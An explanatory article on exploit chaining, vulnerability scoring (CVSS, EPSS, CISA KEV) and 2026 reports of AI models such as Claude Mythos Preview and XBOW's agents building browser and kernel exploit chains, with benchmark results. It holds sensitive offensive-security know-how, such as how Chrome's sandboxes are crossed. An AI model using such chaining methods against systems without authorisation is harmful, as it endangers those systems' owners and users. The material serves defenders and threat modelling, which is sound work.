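# Autonomous exploit chaining by AI, and AI-led threat modelling of attack paths across systems

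## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the barriers between systems

Exploit chaining combines several weaknesses in computer systems, each minor or contained on its own, into a single breach. Human attackers have long done this by hand. AI systems now do much of the same work, in tests and in real attacks, sometimes without a person choosing each step. Defenders try to work out which sequences of steps would take an intruder from the open internet to something worth stealing, and to fix a weakness in each sequence before anyone uses it. This is part of threat modelling, which means working out in advance who could attack a system, by which routes, and what to do about it.

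A vulnerability is a flaw in software, configuration or access rules that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and most seem never to get one.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

Fernfile is a hypothetical product that law firms use to share documents with their clients. Each client logs in and sees a folder of their own papers. Through a programmer's oversight, one little-used page checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the document belongs to them. The login still keeps out people without accounts, but anyone with an account can get past the barrier between clients and read other clients' papers.

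In February a security researcher notices this. She shows that the flaw is real by writing a short program that fetches a document from a second test account of her own, a demonstration known as a proof of concept. Until she tells the company behind Fernfile, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because the maker does not yet know of it. If a criminal had found it first, the law firms would have had no fix to install and no warning to act on.

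She reports it privately. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed flaws, describes the customary steps in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Finders make a reasonable attempt to notify the maker, keep the flaw private for an agreed period while the maker develops a fix, and settle a date for publication. The programme does not impose a disclosure policy, so practice varies. If the fix takes a long time, the maker may suggest a workaround, a manual change such as switching off the faulty page.

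In April the company releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and publishes a description of the flaw the same day. The flaw is now an n-day, a vulnerability that is public or already fixed but still present on machines without the fix. This increases the danger for a law firm that puts off the update, because an attacker can compare the old version of Fernfile with the new one, see which check the company added, and infer the flaw from it.

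Definitions of "zero-day" vary, and published totals depend on which one is used. Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking attackers, counts as a zero-day any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public. An attack on Fernfile in March, when the company knew of the flaw but had not finished the repair, would be a zero-day attack under this definition but not under the stricter one above.

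A flaw from early 2026 shows how short the n-day stage can be. An AI research agent from the firm Hacktron AI independently found a serious vulnerability in BeyondTrust's software. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven. Greig credits AI with the discovery but does not say whether the attackers used it. Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to have AI tools analyse patches and announcements than to look for new zero-days. They counted 141 vulnerabilities exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the increase more to fast exploitation of high-risk flaws than to a surge in zero-days.

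### Barriers inside a system

Designers assume that some part of a system will fail, so they put barriers between the parts. A trust boundary is a barrier between parts that have different rights.

A web browser, for example, has to run code written by strangers to display web pages. It runs this code in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the code can draw on the screen and exchange data with its own website but cannot open the user's files or start other programs. For anything more, such as saving a download, the code must send a request to a more trusted part of the browser, which can refuse. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the component that runs page code and takes complete control of it is still inside the sandbox. To reach the user's files, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the sandbox or in the operating system.

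In a company, the boundaries run between machines and accounts. A retailer, for example, might have a public web server, a few hundred staff accounts and a customer database. The web server can add an order to the database but cannot read the list of customers. A support employee can open one customer's record at a time, and two administrators can read and copy everything. Each of these permissions is called a privilege. A credential is what a user or machine presents to prove its identity to a system, such as a password, a digital key, or the token a browser stores after login so the user doesn't have to retype the password. Anyone who presents a valid credential gets its privileges, even if it belongs to someone else.

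An intruder who takes over the retailer's web server therefore begins with very little access. He might use a second flaw to make himself administrator of that machine. Gaining more rights on a machine is called privilege escalation. As administrator he can read everything on it, perhaps including a password that a technician saved in a maintenance file. If the same password opens the technician's office computer, he can continue there. Going from one machine to the next is called lateral movement. If the technician is also one of the two database administrators, the intruder needs only one more login to reach the customer records.

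The last two moves in this story need no software flaw, because the office computer and the database work as designed and accept a valid login. It therefore helps to distinguish exploit chains from attack paths. An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits in which each supplies something the next one needs. An attack path is any sequence of steps from a starting point to a target, including steps that use stolen passwords or legitimate functions.

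### How defenders record and rank flaws

When the makers of Fernfile publish the flaw in their software, it receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which consists of the letters CVE, the year and a number. The identifier lets a software maker, a government agency and a customer be sure they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not indicate how severe the flaw is. The CVE Program authorises several kinds of organisation to assign identifiers, including software makers, research groups and national response teams.

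Two of the programme's rules affect how the catalogue records chains. Under the first, the assigner decides whether a report describes one vulnerability or several by considering whether a maker could fix the parts independently. Conditions that cause trouble only in combination, such as one memory error that occurs only when another does, count as one vulnerability. A chain through three separately fixable flaws thus appears as three unconnected records. Under the second, insecure default settings can qualify for an identifier, but a well-documented change made by a customer's administrator generally should not. The technician's saved password at the retailer would never appear in the catalogue, although it helped the intruder more than either of the flaws.

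The catalogue has grown very fast. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. A second tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to the use of AI to search for flaws. By VulnCheck's figures, the share that attackers actually exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has about doubled along with the total. Google's count of 141 in eight months is far below what VulnCheck's percentage would imply, so the two companies evidently apply different tests, and neither number should be taken as exact.

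No organisation can fix this many vulnerabilities at once, so defenders use several measures to decide which to fix first. The oldest in wide use is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. According to Sophos, a security company, an analyst scores a vulnerability by answering a fixed set of questions. Some are about how difficult the attack is, such as what privileges the attacker needs beforehand and whether a user has to do something, like open a file. Others are about how much the attack would harm confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system still runs). A formula then converts the answers into a score.

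Fernfile's flaw scores 6.5, or medium, in version 3.1 of the system. An attacker can reach it over the internet without difficulty, needs an ordinary account, and needs no help from a user. This gives an exploitability part of about 2.84. The harm to confidentiality is high, and there is none to integrity or availability, which gives an impact part of about 3.60. The sum is 6.43, which the formula rounds up to the next tenth. Leaking every client's papers could ruin a law firm, but the formula has no input for what the documents are worth to the firm.

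Severity scores also don't measure how likely an attack is. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS, warns against using it alone to assess risk, as the US health-insurance agency CMS notes in its guidance. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The attempt could be against any system, not necessarily the reader's. The first version of EPSS was a simple statistical model, small enough to run in a spreadsheet, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which describes the third version.

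Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the fifth version for 15 June 2026. It covers all of the more than 318,000 published CVEs. The company measured how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The new version scored 0.633, up from 0.514. Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its case against severity scores is still strong, because a policy of fixing everything rated 7.0 or higher can cover more than half of all published vulnerabilities, while attackers use only a small fraction of those.

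The catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), maintained by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is based on evidence of exploitation, not estimates. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry. The flaw must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack, and there must be a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as evidence, even against a decoy machine. A public proof of concept does not, nor does scanning for machines that have the flaw. In early December 2026, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, a tracking page, showed 1,814 entries, well under one percent of all CVEs. The strict conditions make KEV dependable but late, since a flaw can enter only after someone has begun attacking with it.

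In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the others. As Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explains, agencies no longer have to set priorities by CVSS severity scores. They weigh whether the public can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker could automate every step of the exploit, and whether success would give partial or total control. For the most serious flaws, they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, because a patch seldom removes someone who is already inside.

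The directive takes some account of the machine's surroundings, but it and the older measures still assess flaws one at a time. In the newest version of CVSS, the analyst also rates the harm to other systems behind the flawed one, but this rating is general, and the analyst has no map of the retailer's network. A writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes daily notes on attacks, observed that a flaw scoring 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that criminals are using in chains. *Frontier AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Hacker News, argues that AI models able to chain exploits have made CVSS, EPSS and KEV a bare minimum, and that defenders must also consider misconfigurations and reachability. It offers no data, but the retailer's case is consistent with its argument, since two modest flaws and a saved password exposed the whole database.

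### AI agents

A language model by itself only produces text, and a person has to carry out whatever the text suggests. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, which are ordinary programs such as a command line, a web browser or a scanner that lists the machines on a network. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command on a real computer and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. If a command fails, the model receives the error message and can try something else. Commands run with the privileges of the account that runs them, and an agent that finds a password in a file can log in with it as a human intruder would. Agents operate with different degrees of autonomy. A person may approve each command, step in only when the agent gets stuck, or name a target and return for the result. A report that an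 AI "carried out" an attack is hard to interpret without knowing which of these happened.

Many organisations put off fixing a contained flaw because they reason that an attacker would have to find others to combine with it, and that few people have the skill and patience. Cheap agents that try combinations against many targets at once would weaken that reasoning. One of the two recurring questions in this subject is whether autonomy makes chaining more dangerous or mostly speeds up what capable attackers could already do. The other is whether threat modelling can lead to earlier repairs. The law firms patched Fernfile because a researcher happened to look at the right page, and a flaw enters KEV only once attacks have begun. A defender who can model the attack paths through a network might identify the weakness that matters before either event, provided the model is accurate and someone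 makes the repair in time.

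## How minor flaws combine into a breach

Every exploit has preconditions (what an attacker must have for it to work) and postconditions (what the attacker has afterwards). These can be positions, such as a connection to the office network; rights, such as an ordinary account; knowledge, such as the name of a server; or objects left in place, such as a file on a disk. In an exploit chain, the postconditions of one exploit meet preconditions of the next.

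Let H be the set of things the attacker has. A step s is possible when H contains everything in pre(s), the step's preconditions. If the step succeeds, H grows to H ∪ post(s), the old set plus the step's postconditions. In a chain, earlier steps make possible later ones that were impossible at the start. A sequence still counts as a chain if some gains aren't used until several steps later.

In October 2026, attackers chained three flaws in Ivanti's Connect Secure, a VPN appliance that staff use to reach the office network from home. *Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the first flaw let the attackers past the login, the second let them write a file, and the third gave them root, the account with complete control of the machine. *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS* (Alum, 2026) describes the second flaw as the bridge between the other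 two, although it looks trivial and scored only 4.3 on the CVSS severity scale. It works only for someone who has logged in, and according to Intruder's tracking page, *CVE-2026-118527*, it lets that person put a file of their own in a predictable place on the disk. The attackers extracted stored credentials and administrator passwords. Volexity, the security firm that discovered the break-in, judged that they were preparing to move into the rest of the victim's network.

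Flaws in the same product do not always form a chain. The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks on Artifactory, a server where companies store the components of their software. Attackers chained two flaws to gain administrator control and exploited a third separately. A company that fixed only the third would still have been vulnerable to the chain.

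Defenders can break a chain by repairing any necessary link, whereas a single severe flaw that takes the attacker from the starting point to the target in one step must itself be repaired. By mid-October Ivanti had a patch for the login flaw, which was enough to stop attackers without login credentials from using this chain. Ivanti released patches for the other two flaws at the end of the month (Kovacs, 2026, *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain*). For about two weeks, anyone who could log in by other means, such as with a stolen password, could still exploit those two flaws.

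Repeated attempts at the same flaw aren't a chain either. An attacker who runs an unreliable exploit fifty times starts the fiftieth attempt with the same H as the first. But if a failed attempt reveals something useful, such as an error message that confirms a user's name, H has grown and the attempt counts as a link.

### Four findings at one company

Suppose an auditor examines an invented company and reports four weaknesses.

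- **A:** The public web server shows the names of internal machines in its error messages. One of them runs a help tool for the company's programmers.
- **B:** The help tool displays diagnostic files without requiring a login, provided the request comes from inside the company. The web server can pass requests on to internal machines by name, an arrangement the company made for staff who work from home. A request that takes this route reaches the help tool as an internal one.
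- **C:** The help tool reads files with the rights of the build account, which the company's programs use to assemble new software. This account can read the entire configuration store, a central collection of settings, although it needs only a small part.
- **D:** The store contains a key for reading the customer database. A cloud provider hosts the database, which accepts the key from anywhere.

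The table shows the CVSS 3.1 score that an analyst might give each finding in isolation.

| Finding | What the attacker must have | What the attacker has afterwards | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Access to the public website | The help tool's name | 5.3, medium |
| B | The name, and a way to send a request from inside | The build account's reading rights | 4.3, medium |
| C | The build account's reading rights | The contents of the configuration store | 3.5, low |
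| D | The contents of the store | The key, and with it every customer record | 5.7, medium |

Each score is defensible. Anyone on the internet can use A, but it reveals only a few machine names. B exposes diagnostic files to people already on the company's network. C gives an internal account access to more settings than it needs. D could expose a lot of data, but only to someone who can already read the store. Like the technician's saved password at the retailer, C and D wouldn't appear in the CVE catalogue.

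An outside attacker who combines the findings first gets the help tool's name from an error message. He sends a request to that name through the web server, and the tool treats the request as internal. Through the tool, he reads the configuration store, finds a valid key and uses it to log in to the customer database, without anything crashing. He has then crossed the barriers between the internet and the company, between a visitor and the build account, and around the customer data, in that order.

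The company could stop the attacker by fixing any one of the four flaws, provided he has no other way to get what that flaw gave him. Which one to fix depends on the rest of the network.

### Whether a flaw can be harmless by itself

People who postpone a repair often call the flaw harmless on its own. This can be taken to mean that an attacker who starts from outside and uses only this flaw causes no loss that the owner cares about. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, makes a related distinction between enablers, which expand what an attacker can do next, and outcomes, which cause the damage. A, B and C are mainly enablers. D leads directly to an outcome, and seems minor only because the auditor assumes that strangers can't reach the store.

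A flaw that only leaks information, like A, changes nothing on any machine. How much harm the leak can cause depends on what someone can do with the information. The name of the help tool would be useless if the web server did not forward requests. If the error message had contained a password, the same programming mistake could have been enough for a breach.

A function that works as designed is harder to classify. The web server forwards requests as the administrators intended, and staff depend on it, so the forwarding is a step in an attack path and not a link in an exploit chain. One could object that the flaw is in the forwarding, not the help tool. The attacker needs both, and which one is called the flaw depends partly on which team will make the repair.

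The harm from a leaked password depends on what access the attacker already has. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) compares two flaws that each reveal the administrator's password. In the first, a stranger gets the password from a web server. The analyst should count only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody knows whether the stranger can reach anywhere to use it. In the second, the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine. The analyst should then count full harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, because the attacker can log in again as administrator.

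If software inside a sandbox has a flaw, the sandbox protects only what lies outside it. An attacker confined to a browser's sandbox may still be able to read the page, which could be a bank statement. A flaw in the sandbox itself is useless to an attacker who has no code running inside. An analyst could reasonably describe each flaw as contained, even though each one removes the barrier that contains the other.

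In all these cases, the preconditions and postconditions are properties of the flaw itself, but the harm also depends on the setting. FIRST's guidance on software libraries, which are ready-made components that many products share, supports this view. An analyst who scores a flaw in a library should assume a reasonable worst case, such as programs using the library to process images from strangers on the internet. If a product contains the library but never runs the faulty part, the score for that product is 0.

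The harm a flaw can do depends on its setting, even if the flaw is dangerous almost everywhere. Such a flaw is so widely dangerous because nearly every setting supplies what it needs, and isolating the machine can still make it unreachable. A software maker has to publish a single rating because it has thousands of customers and can't see their networks, but that doesn't justify a customer treating the rating as a measure of the danger to its own network. FIRST provides extra questions that customers can use to adjust a score to their circumstances. NVD, the US database, explains that it publishes only the unadjusted base scores, so a customer who takes a number from it has not yet considered the setting.

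Even the adjusted score can be misleading. In one of FIRST's examples, a database flaw's score falls from 5.1 to 4.9 because the database is on a protected network. An analyst at the invented company would lower the score of the help tool's flaw for the same reason, since only insiders are supposed to reach the tool. That lower score would be wrong because the web server forwards requests to the tool, but the analyst would notice this only by looking beyond the tool itself.

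### Scoring flaws one at a time

Severity scores miss chains mainly because they rate a flaw lower if the attacker first needs an account or a position on the internal network. In a chain, an earlier link provides that access. Finding D has an impact part of about 3.60 and an exploitability part of about 2.07, which add up to 5.7 after rounding. Without the two access requirements, the exploitability part would be about 3.89 and the score 7.5. A, B and C together remove those requirements, but no formula that scores D alone can reflect this.

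FIRST's user guide gives analysts advice on chaining, which it describes as "not a formal metric". An analyst who describes a chain should name its vulnerabilities and publish their separate scores next to the combined one. The analyst may also name general types of flaw that often occur together, which warns users without giving attackers specific new ideas.

To score a chain, the analyst combines the least restrictive exploitability ratings with the most harmful impact ratings. In FIRST's worked example, an attacker with no account can exploit the first flaw over the internet, with some limited participation by a user of the machine, and run code, but with little harm. The second flaw does great harm but requires an ordinary account on the machine. The first flaw supplies that access, so the chain gets the first flaw's exploitability and the second flaw's impact. The chain still requires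 the user's participation, even though the second flaw alone does not. The example therefore takes all its exploitability ratings from the first flaw, although a literal reading of the rule would allow the analyst to choose the least restrictive value for each rating separately. The second flaw is far from minor, since a flaw with identical ratings scores 8.5 in the guide.

For the invented company, this method combines the exploitability of A with the impact of D and gives the chain a score of 7.5, or high. This is a better guide to the danger than any of the four separate scores. But the method ignores the number of steps, and the attack could fail at each one. If each of four steps worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work only about 41 percent of the time. More importantly, an analyst can score a chain only after someone has found it.

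Public records rarely include a combined score. The three Ivanti flaws can be fixed separately, and each has its own CVE entry. Alum, who writes for the security company Suriq, observed that no score described the chain they formed. He looked at the five flaws in one week of Suriq's coverage that attackers were exploiting or actively probing. Three had low scores or a low rating from the product's own maker, a fourth had no score, and the fifth was rated 9.8. Two other flaws rated 9.8 led the security news that week without any reported attacks. The sample is small and comes from a company that sells monitoring, and only some of the cases involved chains. It illustrates how a queue sorted by severity can fail, but is weak evidence of how often that happens.

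### How many sequences are possible

If scores don't reveal chains, defenders can't find them by checking every sequence of flaws by hand, because a big company can easily have thousands of unrepaired flaws, which form too many sequences to check. The number of ordered sequences of k different flaws chosen from n is n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1). For sequences of four, this gives 24 with 4 flaws, 5,040 with 10, about 94 million with 100 and about 994 billion with 1,000. Once n is large, ten times as many flaws means roughly ten thousand times as many four-step sequences.

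Most of these sequences can't work, however, because the attacker doesn't meet the preconditions for every step. The four findings at the invented company can form 60 sequences of two or more steps. An outsider can start only with A because he lacks what the others require. After A, he can use only B, then only C, then only D. Three of the 60 therefore work (A–B, A–B–C and A–B–C–D), and only the last reaches the customer database.

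The same pruning works on a larger scale. Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws, but the attacker can use only three new ones at each step. The attacker then has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 four-step sequences to consider, instead of 994 billion. The numbers are invented, but they show why the difficulty depends more on how many steps each gain makes possible than on the total number of flaws. A password that opens every office computer adds only one item to H, but it may make hundreds of new steps possible.

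This reasoning assumes that someone knows the preconditions. An attacker often discovers them by trying a step and seeing whether it fails, which takes time and can set off an alarm. A defender can inspect the network openly but doesn't know about undiscovered flaws, and may forget legitimate functions such as the web server's forwarding. The notation above also leaves out the possibility that an attacker loses something they had gained. An exploit can crash the machine the attacker was using, or an administrator can change the stolen password during the attack.

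### A chain with a critical link

In October 2020, two US agencies, CISA and the FBI, warned that skilled attackers were combining older flaws in network-access products with a newer flaw in Windows. CISA's *APT Actors Chaining Vulnerabilities Against SLTT, Critical Infrastructure, and Elections Organizations* defines vulnerability chaining as a tactic that exploits several vulnerabilities "in the course of a single intrusion". This definition is looser than the one used here because it would include an intruder who used two unrelated flaws on the same day, but the attacks in the warning meet both definitions.

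The attackers mostly entered through a flaw in Fortinet's VPN software. The flaw itself only let a stranger download system files, but attackers used it to gain access to networks. Once inside, they exploited Zerologon, a flaw in Netlogon, the part of Windows that handles logins. This gave them control of Active Directory, the service that determines who may log in to what across a Windows network. They then used stolen credentials to return through VPN connections and Remote Desktop, a standard Windows tool for using a computer remotely. Those last steps used functions that worked as designed.

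Many of the targets were federal, state and local government networks. In some cases the attackers gained access to systems that support elections, though CISA had no evidence that they altered election data. Later that month, a follow-up from CISA and the FBI, *Russian State Sponsored APT Actor Compromise US Government Targets*, attributed activity against government and aviation networks to a Russian state-sponsored group.

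This chain included a major flaw. CISA called Zerologon critical, and it gave control of the whole directory in one step to anyone who could connect to a domain controller, one of the servers that run Active Directory. Companies normally keep these servers away from the internet, so the attackers used the VPN flaw to reach them. A defender who sorted by severity would have put Zerologon near the top of the list, and Microsoft had released updates for it on 11 August, about two months before the warning. Severity scores were adequate for this link, but the victims had not installed the patch. CISA advised victims with signs of the attack to stop trusting their existing directory and build a new one.

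### A chain of medium-rated flaws

A 2023 case is a closer example of minor flaws with a severe combined effect. In August of that year, Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, released patches for four flaws in J-Web, the web interface administrators use to manage its firewalls and switches. SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Juniper Switches and Firewalls Can Be Chained* reported that Juniper rated each flaw medium but the chain critical. Each flaw scored 5.3, the same as finding A, and the chain scored 9.8.

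Some of the flaws let a stranger place files on the device, and the others let a stranger change certain settings of the program behind the web page. *Critical Vulnerability Affecting Juniper Devices*, an alert from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, classed both effects as a partial loss of integrity. Together, the flaws let strangers run their own programs on the device without logging in. Researchers from the firm watchTowr showed that two of the four flaws were enough. Attackers began using the chain after a working demonstration became public, about ten days after the patches, according to SecurityWeek's *Recent Juniper Flaws Chained in Attacks Following PoC Exploit Publication*.

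Juniper had published both the separate scores and the combined one, as FIRST recommends, but Rapid7 (2023), a security company, thought this "sends a mixed message" and might lead users to believe the danger was moderate. An administrator who sorted a list by individual score would have found four medium-severity entries and no sign that they were related. Rapid7 also noted that about 10,000 Juniper devices were reachable from the internet, though it couldn't tell how many were vulnerable.

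On 18 September, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck showed that one of the settings flaws was enough for a breach by itself, as iTnews reported in *Juniper Networks acknowledges new spin on firewall vulnerability*. CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, updated its *Security Advisory 2023-059* (2023) the next day. The new method did not need an uploaded file. The flaw had therefore been critical all along, and was rated medium because of what people knew in August.

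This weakens the case as an example of individually harmless flaws but doesn't invalidate it. Attackers used the chain while every flaw in it was publicly rated medium, and defenders had only those ratings to go by. *Tracking News*, published by the vulnerability scanner maker Greenbone, lists the settings flaw at 9.8 on its own. One of the flaws that let strangers upload files is still rated 5.3.

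## Exploit chains that AI has built within one product

An outside attacker needed at most two flaws to run their own programs on Juniper's devices. Browsers and operating systems usually take more, because their makers put several layers of protection around the parts that handle untrusted data. Getting through every layer used to be the work of a few specialist teams. In 2026, AI models built exploit chains against Chrome, Linux and WordPress, among others, with very different amounts of human help.

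### Why browsers and operating systems take several flaws

Google's Chrome browser runs a web page's code inside two sandboxes, as Dolan-Gavitt explains in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026). The inner one belongs to V8, the component that runs the page's JavaScript, and confines most of V8's data to a reserved region of memory. An attacker who corrupts that data has extensive control inside the region but can't yet run code directly on the processor. The outer sandbox, the kind described earlier, keeps page code away from the rest of the machine. The operating system enforces it around the renderer, the part of Chrome that draws the page and contains V8.

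A malicious page therefore usually needs one flaw to corrupt V8's data, a second to escape V8's sandbox and a third to escape the renderer. Getting past a single barrier sometimes takes two flaws, because browsers and operating systems place code and data at unpredictable positions in memory. An attacker who can overwrite memory may first need another flaw to find the right position.

The main boundary in an operating system is between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. Most Linux flaws aren't very useful on their own, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. One may reveal a little of the kernel's memory and another may let a program change a small part of it, but neither gives control by itself. Severe flaws in kernel code that handles network traffic are an exception. That code takes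 data directly from strangers, so a single flaw there can let an attacker bypass every barrier at once.

### Five tasks behind the word "autonomous"

Building a chain involves at least five tasks:

- choosing the target
- finding flaws in it
- turning each flaw into a working exploit
- deciding which exploits to join, and in what order
- repairing the chain when a part fails, for example because the maker has fixed that flaw

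An AI model can do some of these tasks while people do the rest, and writers call several different divisions of the work "autonomous". A model that writes exploits for flaws someone gives it saves an expert a lot of time. A model that also notices when exploiting one flaw provides what is needed to exploit another is doing the chaining itself. People usually contribute in less visible ways, by setting up the test machine, supplying the source code and checking whether the result is real.

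### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Shortly before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Claude was not yet producing chains of this kind.

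According to Understanding AI, the same team had nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or sometimes four flaws in the Linux kernel. These chains gave a user without special permissions complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues describe the model's work on Linux as autonomous. They say that the model wrote the browser chain, but they do not call that work autonomous.

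The researchers chose a program, put it and its source code in a closed-off environment without internet access, and asked the model in one paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might be wrong, and ran the program to test its guesses. The researchers ran many copies of the model and gave each a different file so that the copies would not all find the same flaw. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each finding was real and important. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a way to run code on a remote machine and had a working exploit the next morning.

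One result from this search resembles a chain inside a single piece of code. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained two errors in its network code for 27 years. The first was usually harmless. Normal traffic could not reach the second, but the first error made it reachable, and together they let a stranger crash the machine over the network. Carlini and colleagues count the pair as one vulnerability, which fits the CVE Program's rule about conditions that cause trouble only in combination. Still, the model reasoned from one error to the other much as it would have to between the links of a chain.

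Mythos Preview couldn't turn every flaw it found into a working exploit. One flaw it failed to exploit was in a product that runs virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud providers use to keep customers apart on shared hardware. The flaw let a customer's system write into the host's memory, which could conceivably serve as one link of a chain.

#### The Firefox comparison

The most quoted figures for Mythos Preview come from a test on Firefox. Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws it had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which the next version fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it gained control of some of the processor's registers, which is most of the way to an exploit.

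Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox, from the original test environment, so the exploits would not have broken into an ordinary user's computer. The figures count successful attempts, not different flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* gives a success rate of 72.4 percent, which is evidently a share of about 250 attempts at flaws that the older model had already found, since 181 is 72.4 percent of 250. The article instead describes it as the share of vulnerabilities found by the newer model that it could exploit.

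The test shows a very large improvement in writing exploits. It does not measure chaining, because the flaws were provided and the barrier that would have required another link in the chain was absent.

A broader test in the same report required the models to find the flaws themselves. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 in ten fully patched programs.

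### Anthropic's exploit measurements of May 2026

Six weeks later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, published results on harder tests, two of which came mainly from university researchers. ExploitBench covers 41 old flaws in V8. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixed it, and tries to get as far as it can towards a full exploit, with 300 turns and three trials. Sixteen automatic checks, in five levels, record its progress. At the first levels the model only has to trigger the flaw, at the middle levels it has to control memory inside V8's sandbox, and at the upper levels it has to escape that sandbox. The top level is full control of the V8 process, comparable to control of one browser tab. The test does not cover the renderer's sandbox.

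The second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 old flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that demonstrates it, and has two hours to get code running with rights it should not have. In the main runs, the testers switched off the optional defences.

| Test | What the model received | Barriers in place | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
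|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Flaws already found | Browser sandbox removed | 2 successful attempts | 181 successful attempts |
| ExploitBench | Vulnerable version and patch | V8's sandbox | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 flaws |
| ExploitGym | Source code, description, demonstration | Optional defences off | 15 of 898 flaws | 157 of 898 flaws |

ExploitBench is the most relevant to exploit chains because it keeps the sandbox in place. Every model could trigger the flaws, and the Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards made some progress inside the sandbox. Only Mythos Preview escaped it in more than half the cases.

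In another 69 ExploitGym tasks, which the test did not count as successes, Mythos Preview reached the goal through a flaw other than the intended one. These results are relevant to the fifth task, repairing a chain, because a model that finds another way to the same result could replace a part that stopped working. The totals don't show whether the model first tried the intended flaw and failed.

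ExploitBench also examined how reliable the exploits were. For one V8 flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the researchers, had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Reliability is especially valuable in a chain because each step adds another chance of failure. Raising the reliability of each of four steps from 80 to 99 percent raises the reliability of the whole chain from about 41 to about 96 percent.

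In a third test, SCONE-bench, the models had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. The targets were copies of twelve smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules. Thieves had attacked the original contracts after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the exploits from that data. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all twelve. It took a simulated $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best model.

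Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within six to twelve months, but outside teams were building comparable chains with a publicly available model sooner than that.

### XBOW's Chrome chain

XBOW, a security firm, built an exploit chain from three flaws in Chrome between 2 and 7 August 2026. Its agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. When someone opened a prepared web page, the chain ran code on their Windows computer without another click. Google confirmed and fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, the first full-chain reward under rules Google introduced in April.

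The first flaw was in V8 and gave the page control of the memory inside V8's sandbox. The second was in the code that displays animated WebP images, and allowed a single write to memory outside that sandbox. V8's designers had deliberately left one kind of data unprotected, but another part of Chrome relied on it. The third flaw was in Crashpad, the program that handles Chrome's crashes. It runs outside the renderer's sandbox, so an attacker who could make it run their code had crossed the last barrier.

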